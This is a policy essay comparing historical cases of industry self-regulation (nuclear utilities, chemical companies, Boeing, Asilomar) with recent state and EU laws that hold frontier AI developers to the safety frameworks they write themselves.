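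The second plan was better than an appeal to conscience because it let physicists keep much of the credit they would have lost by staying silent. OpenAI had nothing similar to offer the groups that copied GPT-2 eighty years later. But nobody could punish a physicist who refused to take part, and the silence unexpectedly drew attention in the Soviet Union, where the physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that the American journal *Physical Review* was publishing fewer papers on fission. They took this as confirmation that nuclear weapons were a grave possibility and pressed Moscow harder to act. Kurchatov had already told his government about the possible military uses of fission in 1939.

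American officials took control in June 1942, when the Manhattan Project brought the Allies' research groups together. They checked researchers' backgrounds and limited what each person could know. After the war, Congress made categories of nuclear information secret by default. The Soviet Union still built a bomb within a few years, with help from wartime spies. So compulsory secrecy, too, failed against a determined rival, and it may have accelerated the arms race.

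An AI laboratory that suddenly stopped publishing about one training method could tip off its rivals in the same way. The signal would probably be fainter than it was for Kurchatov, because AI companies already withhold so much for commercial reasons.

### Biologists and recombinant DNA

In the 1970s biologists went further than Szilard and paused the research itself. They had learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and Paul Berg of Stanford and several colleagues worried that bacteria might acquire cancer-causing genes or resistance to antibiotics. The group published an open letter asking for a voluntary moratorium, which won considerable support. In February 1975 a larger group, almost all of them life scientists, met at Asilomar in California and proposed ways to assess and contain the risks of experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for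 the researchers it funded, based mainly on these proposals.

Biologists wrote most of the rules, and their main funder enforced them. Laboratories that ignored the guidelines risked losing their grants, though those that took no federal money risked less.

The people of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, wanted a say as well. On the evening the guidelines came out, Mayor Alfred Vellucci held a hearing and declared that "no one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake." A local review board then met in public twice a week throughout the autumn, knowing that the city might ban the research if the board could not agree on acceptable rules. In February 1977 the city council passed an ordinance that required regular laboratory inspections, which the federal guidelines did not. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. The strict local rules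 evidently did not drive the research away, although companies had good reasons to stay near Harvard and MIT anyway.

The moratorium is still one of the best examples for the internalist. The biologists identified a danger before any accident and gave up promising experiments because of it. But they probably expected official rules to follow, since the National Academy of Sciences had asked Berg's group to advise the National Institutes of Health before the letter appeared. They also gave up some months of research, whereas an AI company that pauses may lose customers.

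Frontier AI developers have no single public funder that could make a conference's recommendations a condition of funding. The nearest equivalent may be the companies that supply computing power, but in 2019 Google gave free computing power to the people replicating GPT-2.

### Doctors and human subjects

Doctors had a code for research on human subjects before the United States had detailed rules. In 1964 the World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, which called on doctors to obtain subjects' consent. But doctors at the US Public Health Service continued the Tuskegee study, in which they left Black men with syphilis untreated, until the press exposed it in 1972.

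Congress responded by creating a national commission, which published the Belmont Report in 1979. The report based research ethics on respect for persons, beneficence and justice. *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science* (Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza, 2025) credits it with prompting research institutions to set up review boards and teaching researchers to think about informed consent. These boards can refuse to approve a study, which the people who wrote a professional code could not do.

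Other scientists had no selfish reason to object to the Tuskegee study, because leaving the men untreated did not harm any researcher's work. AI developers would be in a similar position if a model harmed strangers. Medicine's remedy, asking each subject for consent, is harder to apply to AI because a developer cannot ask everyone whom a model might harm.

The case is also a problem for externalists who simply trust governments, because the doctors worked for one. The review boards are also part of research institutions, and they differ from the old codes mainly in that someone other than the researcher must approve the work before it begins.

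### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The Canadian industry launched a safety programme called Responsible Care the following year. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1989 and required every member to take part. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s, and that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

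Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government thought untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe.

Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to make an effort but did not set the results they had to achieve. For example, members had to keep reducing waste, but each set its own target and could in principle comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress every year. The association could expel a company but had never expelled one for failing to meet the programme's requirements. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish one another.

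King and Lenox tested the programme with data that American factories have had to report to the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They added up each facility's emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared the total with what they would expect from a facility of that size in the same line of business.

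Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began, and afterwards they improved no faster. In the simpler analyses they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. In one model, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies that had not joined.

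They blame opportunism for the poor result. A company with a bad record could join to look like the others and then do little, because outsiders could not easily tell whether it was following the codes. If it later had an accident, it could cite its membership as evidence that it had taken care. The members shared a reputation much as fishermen share a lake, but a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what the public believes, while fishermen who overfish run out of fish whatever anyone believes.

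The study is limited because it measured toxic emissions, not accidents or worker injuries, and its models explained only about 5–7% of the variation in how companies improved relative to their peers. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. But the study compared members with a large group of similar companies that did not take part, and most arguments about self-regulation lack such a comparison.

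The industry later made changes. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes its reply that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify a new security programme. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal report found that his work with Lenox had directly helped improve the programme. If so, outsiders were able to help improve it because the law had made companies publish their emissions. Nobody could run a similar study of AI developers today, because no law has produced ten years of comparable figures on how safely they work.

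### Nuclear utilities and their institute

American nuclear utilities had much more success with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. The presidential commission that investigated the accident had told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, while a government regulator prescribed strict rules. Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011) notes that the utilities also wanted to escape tougher regulation by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

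The best-known account of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which describes it as a surprising success. The title refers to the utilities, because a serious accident at one company's plant could ruin the others. Before 1979, they had operated more independently, and many ran reactors much as they ran coal plants, with little appreciation of the greater danger.

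In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which was looking for a model for the oil industry, described how the institute worked. The institute inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people prepared for two weeks, then spent two weeks at the plant. Some were permanent staff and others were on loan from other utilities, so they knew what a well-run plant looked like. The institute paid its staff as well as the industry did, which helped it avoid the shortage of expertise that often hampers government inspectors.

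The institute then graded each site from 1 to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities privately and showed them every grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown. Stoneturn Consultants call this "management by embarrassment". The utilities' mutual insurer could also see the grades and charged less to insure the better plants. A utility that left the institute would probably have lost its insurance.

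These executives were criticising one another's conduct by a shared standard, which is close to what Hart meant by a social rule. Responsible Care also held meetings at which leading companies could press the laggards, but each company there had assessed itself, whereas the nuclear executives were looking at a grade that someone else had given.

The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows both the influence and the limits of peer pressure. From December 1984, inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations repeatedly reported serious problems there, including workers asleep on the job, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not satisfy them. On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut after control-room operators had repeatedly been caught sleeping, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). The company then proposed a recovery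 plan, which a panel convened by the institute condemned. In January 1988 the institute wrote directly to the chairman of a special committee of the company's board about "serious performance problems" at both the plant and headquarters. Several top executives lost their jobs.

The institute had complained for more than two years before the regulator closed a plant, so its influence alone was not enough. But the institute then changed who ran the company, which the regulator had not managed to do. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, describe the regulator as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", which could punish a utility that ignored its peers. They add that the nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry and that regulation had reduced competition among the nuclear companies.

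Some critics doubt that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission posed much of a threat to utilities. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), published by the campaign group POGO, accused the commission of giving in to the industry and leaving it to regulate itself. If the critics are right, the institute may deserve more of the credit, or a threat may work even when the regulator rarely acts on it. Peach Bottom supports the second explanation, because every other utility could see from that one shutdown what might happen to it.

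Average radiation doses among exposed workers fell by more than 90% between the accident and about 2011, and emergency reactor shutdowns became much less frequent. But every utility belonged to the institute, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did. Stricter government rules, better training and long experience could all have contributed to these improvements.

The system also failed badly at least once. In 2002 inspectors found that only a thin layer was holding back the cooling water at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Lochbaum (2017) writes that a breach could have caused an accident worse than Three Mile Island. He says managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection to save money and restart the reactor sooner. Neither the institute nor the regulator had prevented this.

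The public could not judge the plants because the institute kept its grades secret and fought a nine-year court case to protect its documents. In 1985 a review commissioned by the utilities recommended naming the best and worst plants, the only one of its recommendations that the industry rejected. Secrecy may have made staff more candid with inspectors, but it also meant that people living near a plant had to trust an arrangement they could not examine, which is what Rost objects to in AI.

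### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aircraft makers have worked under a public regulator for decades, but the regulator relies on them for much of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration authorizes some Boeing employees to approve technical data on its behalf. In 2011 the National Commission praised this arrangement as a good example of government and industry "sharing" experts. That view was reasonable at the time, because major accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, even though airlines were flying at least ten times as much.

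That same year Boeing was deciding how to respond to a new, more efficient aircraft from its rival Airbus. It chose to modify its existing 737, which was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft and would spare airlines some expensive pilot training. The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. As Barkett and colleagues recount, Boeing gradually gave this software more power and let it rely on a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings activated the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed.

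Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the regulator. A congressional investigation found that managers at the regulator had overruled some of their own engineers who raised concerns about the certification process. The outside rule was still in force, but the people applying it had come to trust the company instead of checking its work. Barkett and colleagues treat this as normalization of deviance.

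Externalists see the same pattern in AI developers' testing of their own models. Boeing could at least compare its new design with fifty years of experience with the 737, whereas each frontier model may have abilities that nobody has tested before. If developers certified their own models, as Google proposes, they would therefore need especially close supervision. An externalist should not count a law as outside enforcement until it is clear who will do the checking.

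The regulator could hardly have avoided delegating some work, because most of the expertise it needed was inside the industry. The nuclear institute had also borrowed industry staff, but its visiting inspectors could not come from the utility they were inspecting, whereas Boeing's representatives were checking their own employer's aircraft.

### When self-regulation works

The chemical and nuclear programmes suggest that self-regulation succeeds only when members can see one another's breaches, there are few enough members to keep track of, an accident at one harms the rest, and someone outside can punish them if they fail. AI developers only partly meet these conditions.

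| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear institute | Frontier AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible breaches | Weak: companies assessed themselves | Strong among members: inspectors graded every site | Weak: developers run most of their own tests |
| Few members | No: about 160 companies in the study | Yes: 26 utilities in 2011 | Yes at the frontier, but rivals can enter |
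| Shared cost of an accident | Yes, through reputation | Yes, through reputation, regulation and insurance | Partly, through reputation and the risk of new laws |
| Credible outside threat | Weak | Strong: a regulator could close a plant | Growing but uncertain |

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that when one company's failure harms the whole industry, each company is tempted to leave prevention to the others. The shared harm also gives companies a reason to police each other, but only if they can see what the others are doing. This may explain why a shared reputation helped the nuclear utilities but did little for the chemical companies.

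The National Commission gives another example that supports the same conclusion. American electric utilities opposed government regulation of coal ash and followed a voluntary plan instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Electric utilities had policed themselves well over nuclear power but badly over ash, so the character of the industry is unlikely to be the whole explanation. With nuclear power, they had a regulator that could close their plants.

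A defender of internal norms could cite the US Navy, which lost a submarine to non-combat causes about every three years between 1915 and 1963. After losing the USS Thresher in 1963, it created a safety programme called SUBSAFE, and by 2011 it had lost no submarine certified under the programme. The Navy did this without an outside regulator, by making separate groups of officers responsible for cost and schedule, design approval, and safety enforcement. But it had no shareholders and no competitors that might launch first.

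These cases cannot show how often self-regulation works. People remember Asilomar because it went well and the 737 MAX because it went badly, but may never hear of programmes that prevented a few accidents or changed nothing. The four conditions also come from the cases they are supposed to explain, and because the nuclear utilities met all four, their success cannot show which one mattered most. A fairer test would list many industries before looking at their safety records, then check whether those that met more of the conditions had fewer accidents.

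Even so, the conditions help identify weak points in AI. Developers can see some of one another's failures, as Hugging Face did in July. But Google's break-ins did not become public for four months, and a skipped test or a badly designed training run may leave no trace outside the company. Embedded evaluators could change this if developers gave them the promised access.

There are few enough frontier AI companies for all their chief executives to meet in one room, as the nuclear executives did. But the nuclear executives had little to gain from another utility's delay, while an AI company that pauses may lose its lead. A new or foreign developer can also stay outside any agreement, whereas nobody could operate an American nuclear plant without a licence.

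A disaster caused by one AI developer would probably bring stricter rules for all of them, which gives each a reason to care how the others behave. But customers who lose confidence in one company can switch to another, so a smaller accident might help that company's rivals. AI developers also have no counterpart to the utilities' mutual insurer, which charged a utility more after a poor inspection.

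Regulators in California and Europe can already punish some breaches, and the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June showed that federal officials can intervene. But no federal agency has settled power to stop an American developer from releasing an unsafe model. In 1979 the nuclear utilities feared a regulator that already existed, while American AI companies are mostly responding to one that Congress may create.

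AI companies could set up their own safety institute without waiting for Congress, but they would face two problems that the National Commission foresaw for oil companies. The commission thought the oil industry's main lobbying group was unfit to run a safety institute because it had a record of opposing stricter rules. The commission also reported a warning from the head of the federal drilling regulator that companies might refuse inspections that exposed their trade secrets. Nuclear utilities could lend one another inspectors because they used similar reactors and had few trade secrets. An AI developer would be much less willing to show its training methods to someone who will soon return to a competitor, so an AI institute would probably need its own permanent inspectors.

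## Laws that hold developers to rules they wrote

American nuclear utilities policed one another under a regulator that could close their plants. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that could give AI developers' safety frameworks similar backing. Developers still write most of the frameworks' content, but a public authority can punish them for ignoring it. How much the laws add depends on who checks compliance, how large the penalty is, and whether a developer may delete a rule it no longer wants to follow.

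### Enforced self-regulation

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out the theory behind such laws, which they call "enforced self-regulation", in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Each firm writes rules for its own circumstances and submits them to a public agency, which approves them or demands stricter ones. Once approved, the rules are legally binding on the firm. The firm's compliance staff do most of the inspecting, and the agency checks that they are competent and independent. If managers overrule these staff, the head of compliance must tell the agency.

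Ayres and Braithwaite expected such rules to fit each firm better than a general statute, to change faster, and to win more commitment from the managers who wrote them. Internalists make much the same claims. But Ayres and Braithwaite also expected some firms to write rules that would help them evade the law's purpose, so an agency has to approve the text.

They wanted penalties to increase if a firm keeps refusing to comply. An agency first tries persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning, then seeks a fine, then prosecutes, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. Persuasion should settle most cases, because the firm knows what the agency can do next. This partly answers Baum's worry about resentment, since a willing firm never faces the harsher penalties. What happened at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant roughly fits this pattern, although one body did the persuading and another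 ordered the shutdown.

### Broad principles or detailed rules

Legislators also have to decide how precisely to write their own part of the law. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) compare principles with rules. A principle might require frontier AI systems to be "safe and secure", while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous abilities using a named protocol. Developers can more easily tell whether they have obeyed a rule, and officials can enforce it more cheaply, but it may go out of date or encourage box-ticking. A principle adapts better to new circumstances but creates more uncertainty and is more expensive to enforce.

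Anthropic's tests of biological knowledge show why a detailed rule would have been risky. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so a law that had prescribed those tests in 2023 would now require developers to run tests that provide little information.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers apply them, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. They expect the law to become more detailed over time. They assume, among other things, that developers are best placed to improve safety practices and that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. An internalist would stress the first assumption and an externalist the second, but they can both be true. If they are, developers should propose safety practices and somebody else should judge them.

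The plan also assumes that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. This is plausible, since an expert can often spot a bad test without knowing how to design a good one. Principles without close oversight would therefore work badly, because developers would have discretion and nobody would review how they used it.

### California, New York and Illinois

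California's SB 53 applies its main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a frontier model. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, the security of model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. SB 53 does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough.

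In the text of the law, California's legislators credited the leading developers with voluntarily making frameworks "an industry best practice", but added that not all developers reported enough to protect the public. In their view, the norm began inside the industry and needed outside enforcement.

No official in California routinely inspects developers. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and large ones must regularly send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a violation, and it requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. If a company skips a test, the Attorney General will probably find out only from one of these employees or from a gap in what the company publishes. The Attorney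 General can then seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment brought the act much closer to California's law and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

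The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs from California's law mainly in creating an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which developers will pay for. The office may write regulations to implement the act and may consider requiring developers to report or publish more. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours and file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in the state. This is registration rather than licensing, because the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details and nobody assesses the model.

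Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had also wanted an audit requirement in California and New York, but the final laws left it out.

Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to follow a framework and undergo an annual audit. The auditor must have technical expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on what it finds. It can see everything it reasonably needs, including passages the developer removed from its public documents, but the developer may make it read them on site and restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material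 departures from the law and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Requiring an audit is a clear improvement on California's arrangement, since an auditor will look at the developer's records without waiting for an employee to complain. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to be lenient. The auditor checks whether the developer obeyed the law, which includes following its own framework, but isn't required to judge whether that framework is strict enough.

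### The European duties and their code

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. These companies therefore have a duty to reduce that risk whatever their own frameworks say. None of the three state laws imposes such a general duty.

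A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show compliance. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting over nine months, with comments from developers and civil society. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a company that signs to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework. The company writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, and describes the safeguards each level of risk would require. Before selling a model, it must carry out a full risk assessment. If the risks are not acceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

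Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter and Meta has declined, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta still has to obey the AI Act, and *Article 55* requires developers outside the code to show the Commission an adequate alternative way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but the code differs from a company's promise because developers who refuse to sign still have the legal duty behind it.

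| Law | Who writes the content | Who checks | Maximum penalty | May a developer weaken its own rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer, on subjects the law lists | The Attorney General, relying mostly on company reports and employees | $1 million per violation | Yes, if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | The developer, on the same subjects | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million | Yes, on the same terms |
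| Illinois SB 315 (framework and audit from 2028) | The developer, on the same subjects | An auditor hired by the developer; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million | Yes, on the same terms |
| EU AI Act and code | The developer, within duties set by the act and, for signatories, the code | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only if it still meets the act; signatories must also stay at the state of the art |

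For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, a $1 million fine under SB 53 equals about 26 minutes of turnover, while a fine of 3% would be $600 million. A $1 million fine can't deter a company from breaking its framework if delaying a model would cost tens of millions, even if the Attorney General is certain to catch the breach. The total could be higher, because SB 53 doesn't say how to count violations and a court might treat one long breach as several. Companies also fear the bad publicity of a lawsuit.

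Under the AI Act, the Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This makes the EU's system the closest of the four to Ayres and Braithwaite's ladder of penalties. Under the American laws, attorneys general can sue for money but cannot halt a release.

Europe may lack the staff to enforce its rules. After finishing the safety chapter, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and praised Britain's AI Security Institute for paying more and recruiting faster. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the strictest duties. If more models pass the act's computing threshold and the number of companies grows well beyond that, the AI Office will have less time for each company.

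### Private verification bodies in California

California enacted SB 813 in September 2026. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, called it a "landmark law" in his office's announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The announcement says the law establishes third-party evaluations under a voluntary framework, and the law's text confirms that the framework is voluntary.

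The version of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how private auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider auditors' expertise, finances and independence from the companies they assess, and decide when to suspend them. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, but the final law assigns the work to an existing agency.

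Under SB 813, a developer can release its models in California without hiring any of these organisations. The law could still improve the Illinois audits, because a developer looking for a competent auditor would have a list of approved ones. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, also creates a state registry of AI auditors.

### Deleting a promise to pause

Suppose a developer's framework says it will pause training if a model passes a dangerous threshold before the matching safeguards are ready. A rival is about to release a better model, so the developer deletes that commitment and keeps training.

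In California, the order of events matters most. If the developer kept training while the promise was still in its framework, it failed to comply with its own rules, and deleting the promise afterwards would not undo the violation. If it deleted the promise first, it has 30 days to publish the new framework with a justification. The law does not require the justification to be a good one, so it would apparently be enough to say that competitors made no such promise.

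However, the developer may not lie about its reasons. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. If the developer cited new scientific evidence while its managers were writing to each other about market share, the Attorney General might have a case. The law also leaves a gap by allowing 30 days for disclosure. A company could arguably adopt the weaker rule, act on it at once and wait 30 days to tell the public, although leaving the old promise on its website in the meantime might count as misleading.

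New York's act will treat the deletion the same way. The new office can add reporting duties, so it could perhaps require developers to send it their frameworks and explain changes more fully, but the act gives it no clear power to reject a change. A developer that deletes its promise before 1 January 2027 does not have to explain the deletion to New York.

From 2028, an Illinois auditor would check whether the developer had kept the promise until deleting it and had published the change on time. If the developer had broken the promise by training for a week before the deletion, the auditor should record a material departure from the framework, which might otherwise have stayed secret. But if the developer had met both requirements, it would pass the audit with a weaker framework than it had the year before.

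The EU regulates the substance more closely. A signatory would have to record how and why its framework had changed, with a version number and date, and keep the framework at least at the state of the art. Without the pause, it would also have to explain how it would keep the risk acceptable, and it could not sell the model until its own assessment found the risk acceptable. The AI Office could challenge that assessment. These rules would not necessarily make the developer restore the promise, because it could argue that better security or monitoring made the promise unnecessary. And if every leading developer had deleted a similar promise, it would be hard to argue that the state of the art still included one.

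All three state laws allow changes like Anthropic's in February 2026, when it removed its pledge and published its reasons. SB 53 punishes a company for breaking the framework it wrote for California, but Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. A promise made only in such a policy seems to fall outside the duty to follow the framework, however prominently the company advertises it. The ban on misleading statements might still apply if the company never intended to keep the promise.

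### How custom becomes a duty

A developer that satisfies these laws can still be sued. California, New York and Illinois all state that the new duties add to existing ones, and one of the oldest is the duty to take reasonable care not to injure others. Someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed them this duty, failed to take reasonable care, and harmed them as a result.

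Courts often look at what others in the same business do. If nearly every frontier developer tests its models for help with biological weapons before release, the tests are evidently practical, and a developer that skips them will struggle to explain why. A custom that developers began without any law requiring it could become part of what a court expects of all of them, including any that never agreed to it. Published frameworks make such a custom easier to show, because a claimant's lawyers can compare a dozen of them.

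However, a court can decide that an industry's custom is not careful enough. In the leading American case, the T.J. Hooper and another tugboat were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a storm sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed the weather forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time.

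In 1932 the appeals court held the tugs' owner liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is usually prudent but never defines prudence, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Radios were cheap and available, so the industry's failure to install them did not excuse the owner.

In another case about a barge, in 1947, Hand suggested that reasonable care requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose delaying a model for safety work would cost $200 million and cut the chance of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point. The delay would prevent $500 million of harm on average, so skipping it would be negligent even if no developer had ever delayed a model.

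The T.J. Hooper therefore counts against strong internalism. Tug owners knew more about towing than the judges did, and a court still overruled them. But it could do so only because radios were already on sale and some captains had bought their own. Judges will find it much harder to identify an equivalent safeguard for frontier models while experts disagree about which ones work. They will probably rely more on industry custom at first, which gives developers considerable influence over the standard they will later have to meet.

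SB 813 applies a similar idea to audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under an approved standard is relevant but does not decide the case. A clean audit can therefore help a developer's defence, but it does not excuse carelessness.

### The White House accord and Congress

The federal government has so far relied on a promise from AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House, agreeing to maintain internal controls and bring in outside auditors. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

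Like the Illinois law, the accord relies on the companies' own controls and an outside auditor, but the consequences differ when an auditor finds a serious failure. In Illinois the developer must publish the finding, and the Attorney General can sue. Under the accord a company risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure. That displeasure may be a real threat to a company that needs export licences or government contracts, but its strength depends more on the president's mood than on the seriousness of the failure.

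The companies also decide how far the oversight extends, which is Wheeler's objection. Von Thun's fear of a cartel would apply to any agreement that a few of the largest companies negotiate privately with a government.

The accord evidently did not satisfy its signatories for long. Two months later, Amodei was asking for a law, and Altman and Brockman were still asking for the kind of assurance about rival laboratories that outside audits should provide.

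Congress had still not passed such a law by the end of November. Democrats can advance their own bills from January, but Trump could veto them.

The state laws provide for a future federal law in different ways. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. New York's office may let a developer file federal incident reports instead of state ones if the federal standard is at least as strict. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law as compliance with its own only if the federal law also requires independent audits at least equivalent to those in Illinois. A federal law modelled on the accord, which lets companies choose the scope of their audits, would probably not qualify, although Congress could still override the Illinois law outright.

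### Giving weak rules the backing of law

Laws of this kind may make poor rules look respectable. A developer could set its thresholds so high that no model reaches them, follow its framework, and truthfully advertise that it complies with California law. Chemical companies with bad records gained similar respectability by joining Responsible Care. An Illinois audit could make the problem worse if customers took it as a certificate of safety, when it mainly shows that the developer followed its own framework.

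Vague wording also makes these laws harder to enforce. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of ignoring its own framework, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. An Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the stricter reading was correct, so a developer that expects lawsuits has an incentive to write rules that can be read more than one way.

But these laws should be compared with the voluntary commitments that came before them. Two in five of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published no framework for severe risks by December 2025, and nobody could fine them for it. California now requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework, review it regularly and report on new models. Even a weak framework gives journalists, employees and courts something definite to compare with the company's conduct. The greater risk is probably that legislators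 will believe they have dealt with the problem and not return to it.

### Discouraging developers from promising more

Developers may promise less if the law holds them to what they say. A company that skips a precaution can be sued if its framework includes it, but breaks no rule if the framework leaves it out. Its lawyers will therefore suggest changing "we will" to "we aim to". Judges have long recognised this problem in negligence cases. American courts generally let a jury hear that a company broke its own safety rule, but many refuse to treat the rule as the legal standard, partly because that would punish companies for setting themselves stricter standards than the law requires.

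The present laws probably do little to discourage ambitious promises, because the penalties are small and avoidable. For the same reason, they do little to make developers keep those promises. Suppose a promise would earn a developer $5 million in goodwill, and there is a 20% chance that the developer will later prefer to break it and pay a $1 million fine. The expected penalty is $200,000, so the promise is still worth making. If the developer deletes the promise before breaking it, there is no penalty.

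If the fine in this example were $100 million and the developer could not withdraw the promise, the expected penalty would be $20 million, and a sensible company would not make it. Forbidding developers to weaken their frameworks would therefore make existing promises more reliable but new ones rarer. It would also lock in mistakes, such as the testing schedule that Anthropic found was leading to rushed work.

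Legislators could avoid much of this by setting minimum requirements themselves, so that a developer cannot escape the most important precautions by not promising them. They could be more lenient about promises beyond the minimum, for example by letting a developer withdraw one after 90 days' public notice. A company under sudden pressure from a rival would then have to wait, which would give employees and officials time to object. A developer correcting a real mistake would also have to wait, unless a regulator could approve the change sooner.

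The American laws omit that power of approval from Ayres and Braithwaite's design. To use it well, a regulator would need staff who could tell whether a change to a developer's rules fixes a mistake or weakens a commitment, which is a good reason to build its expertise as urgently as Schuett and colleagues recommend.
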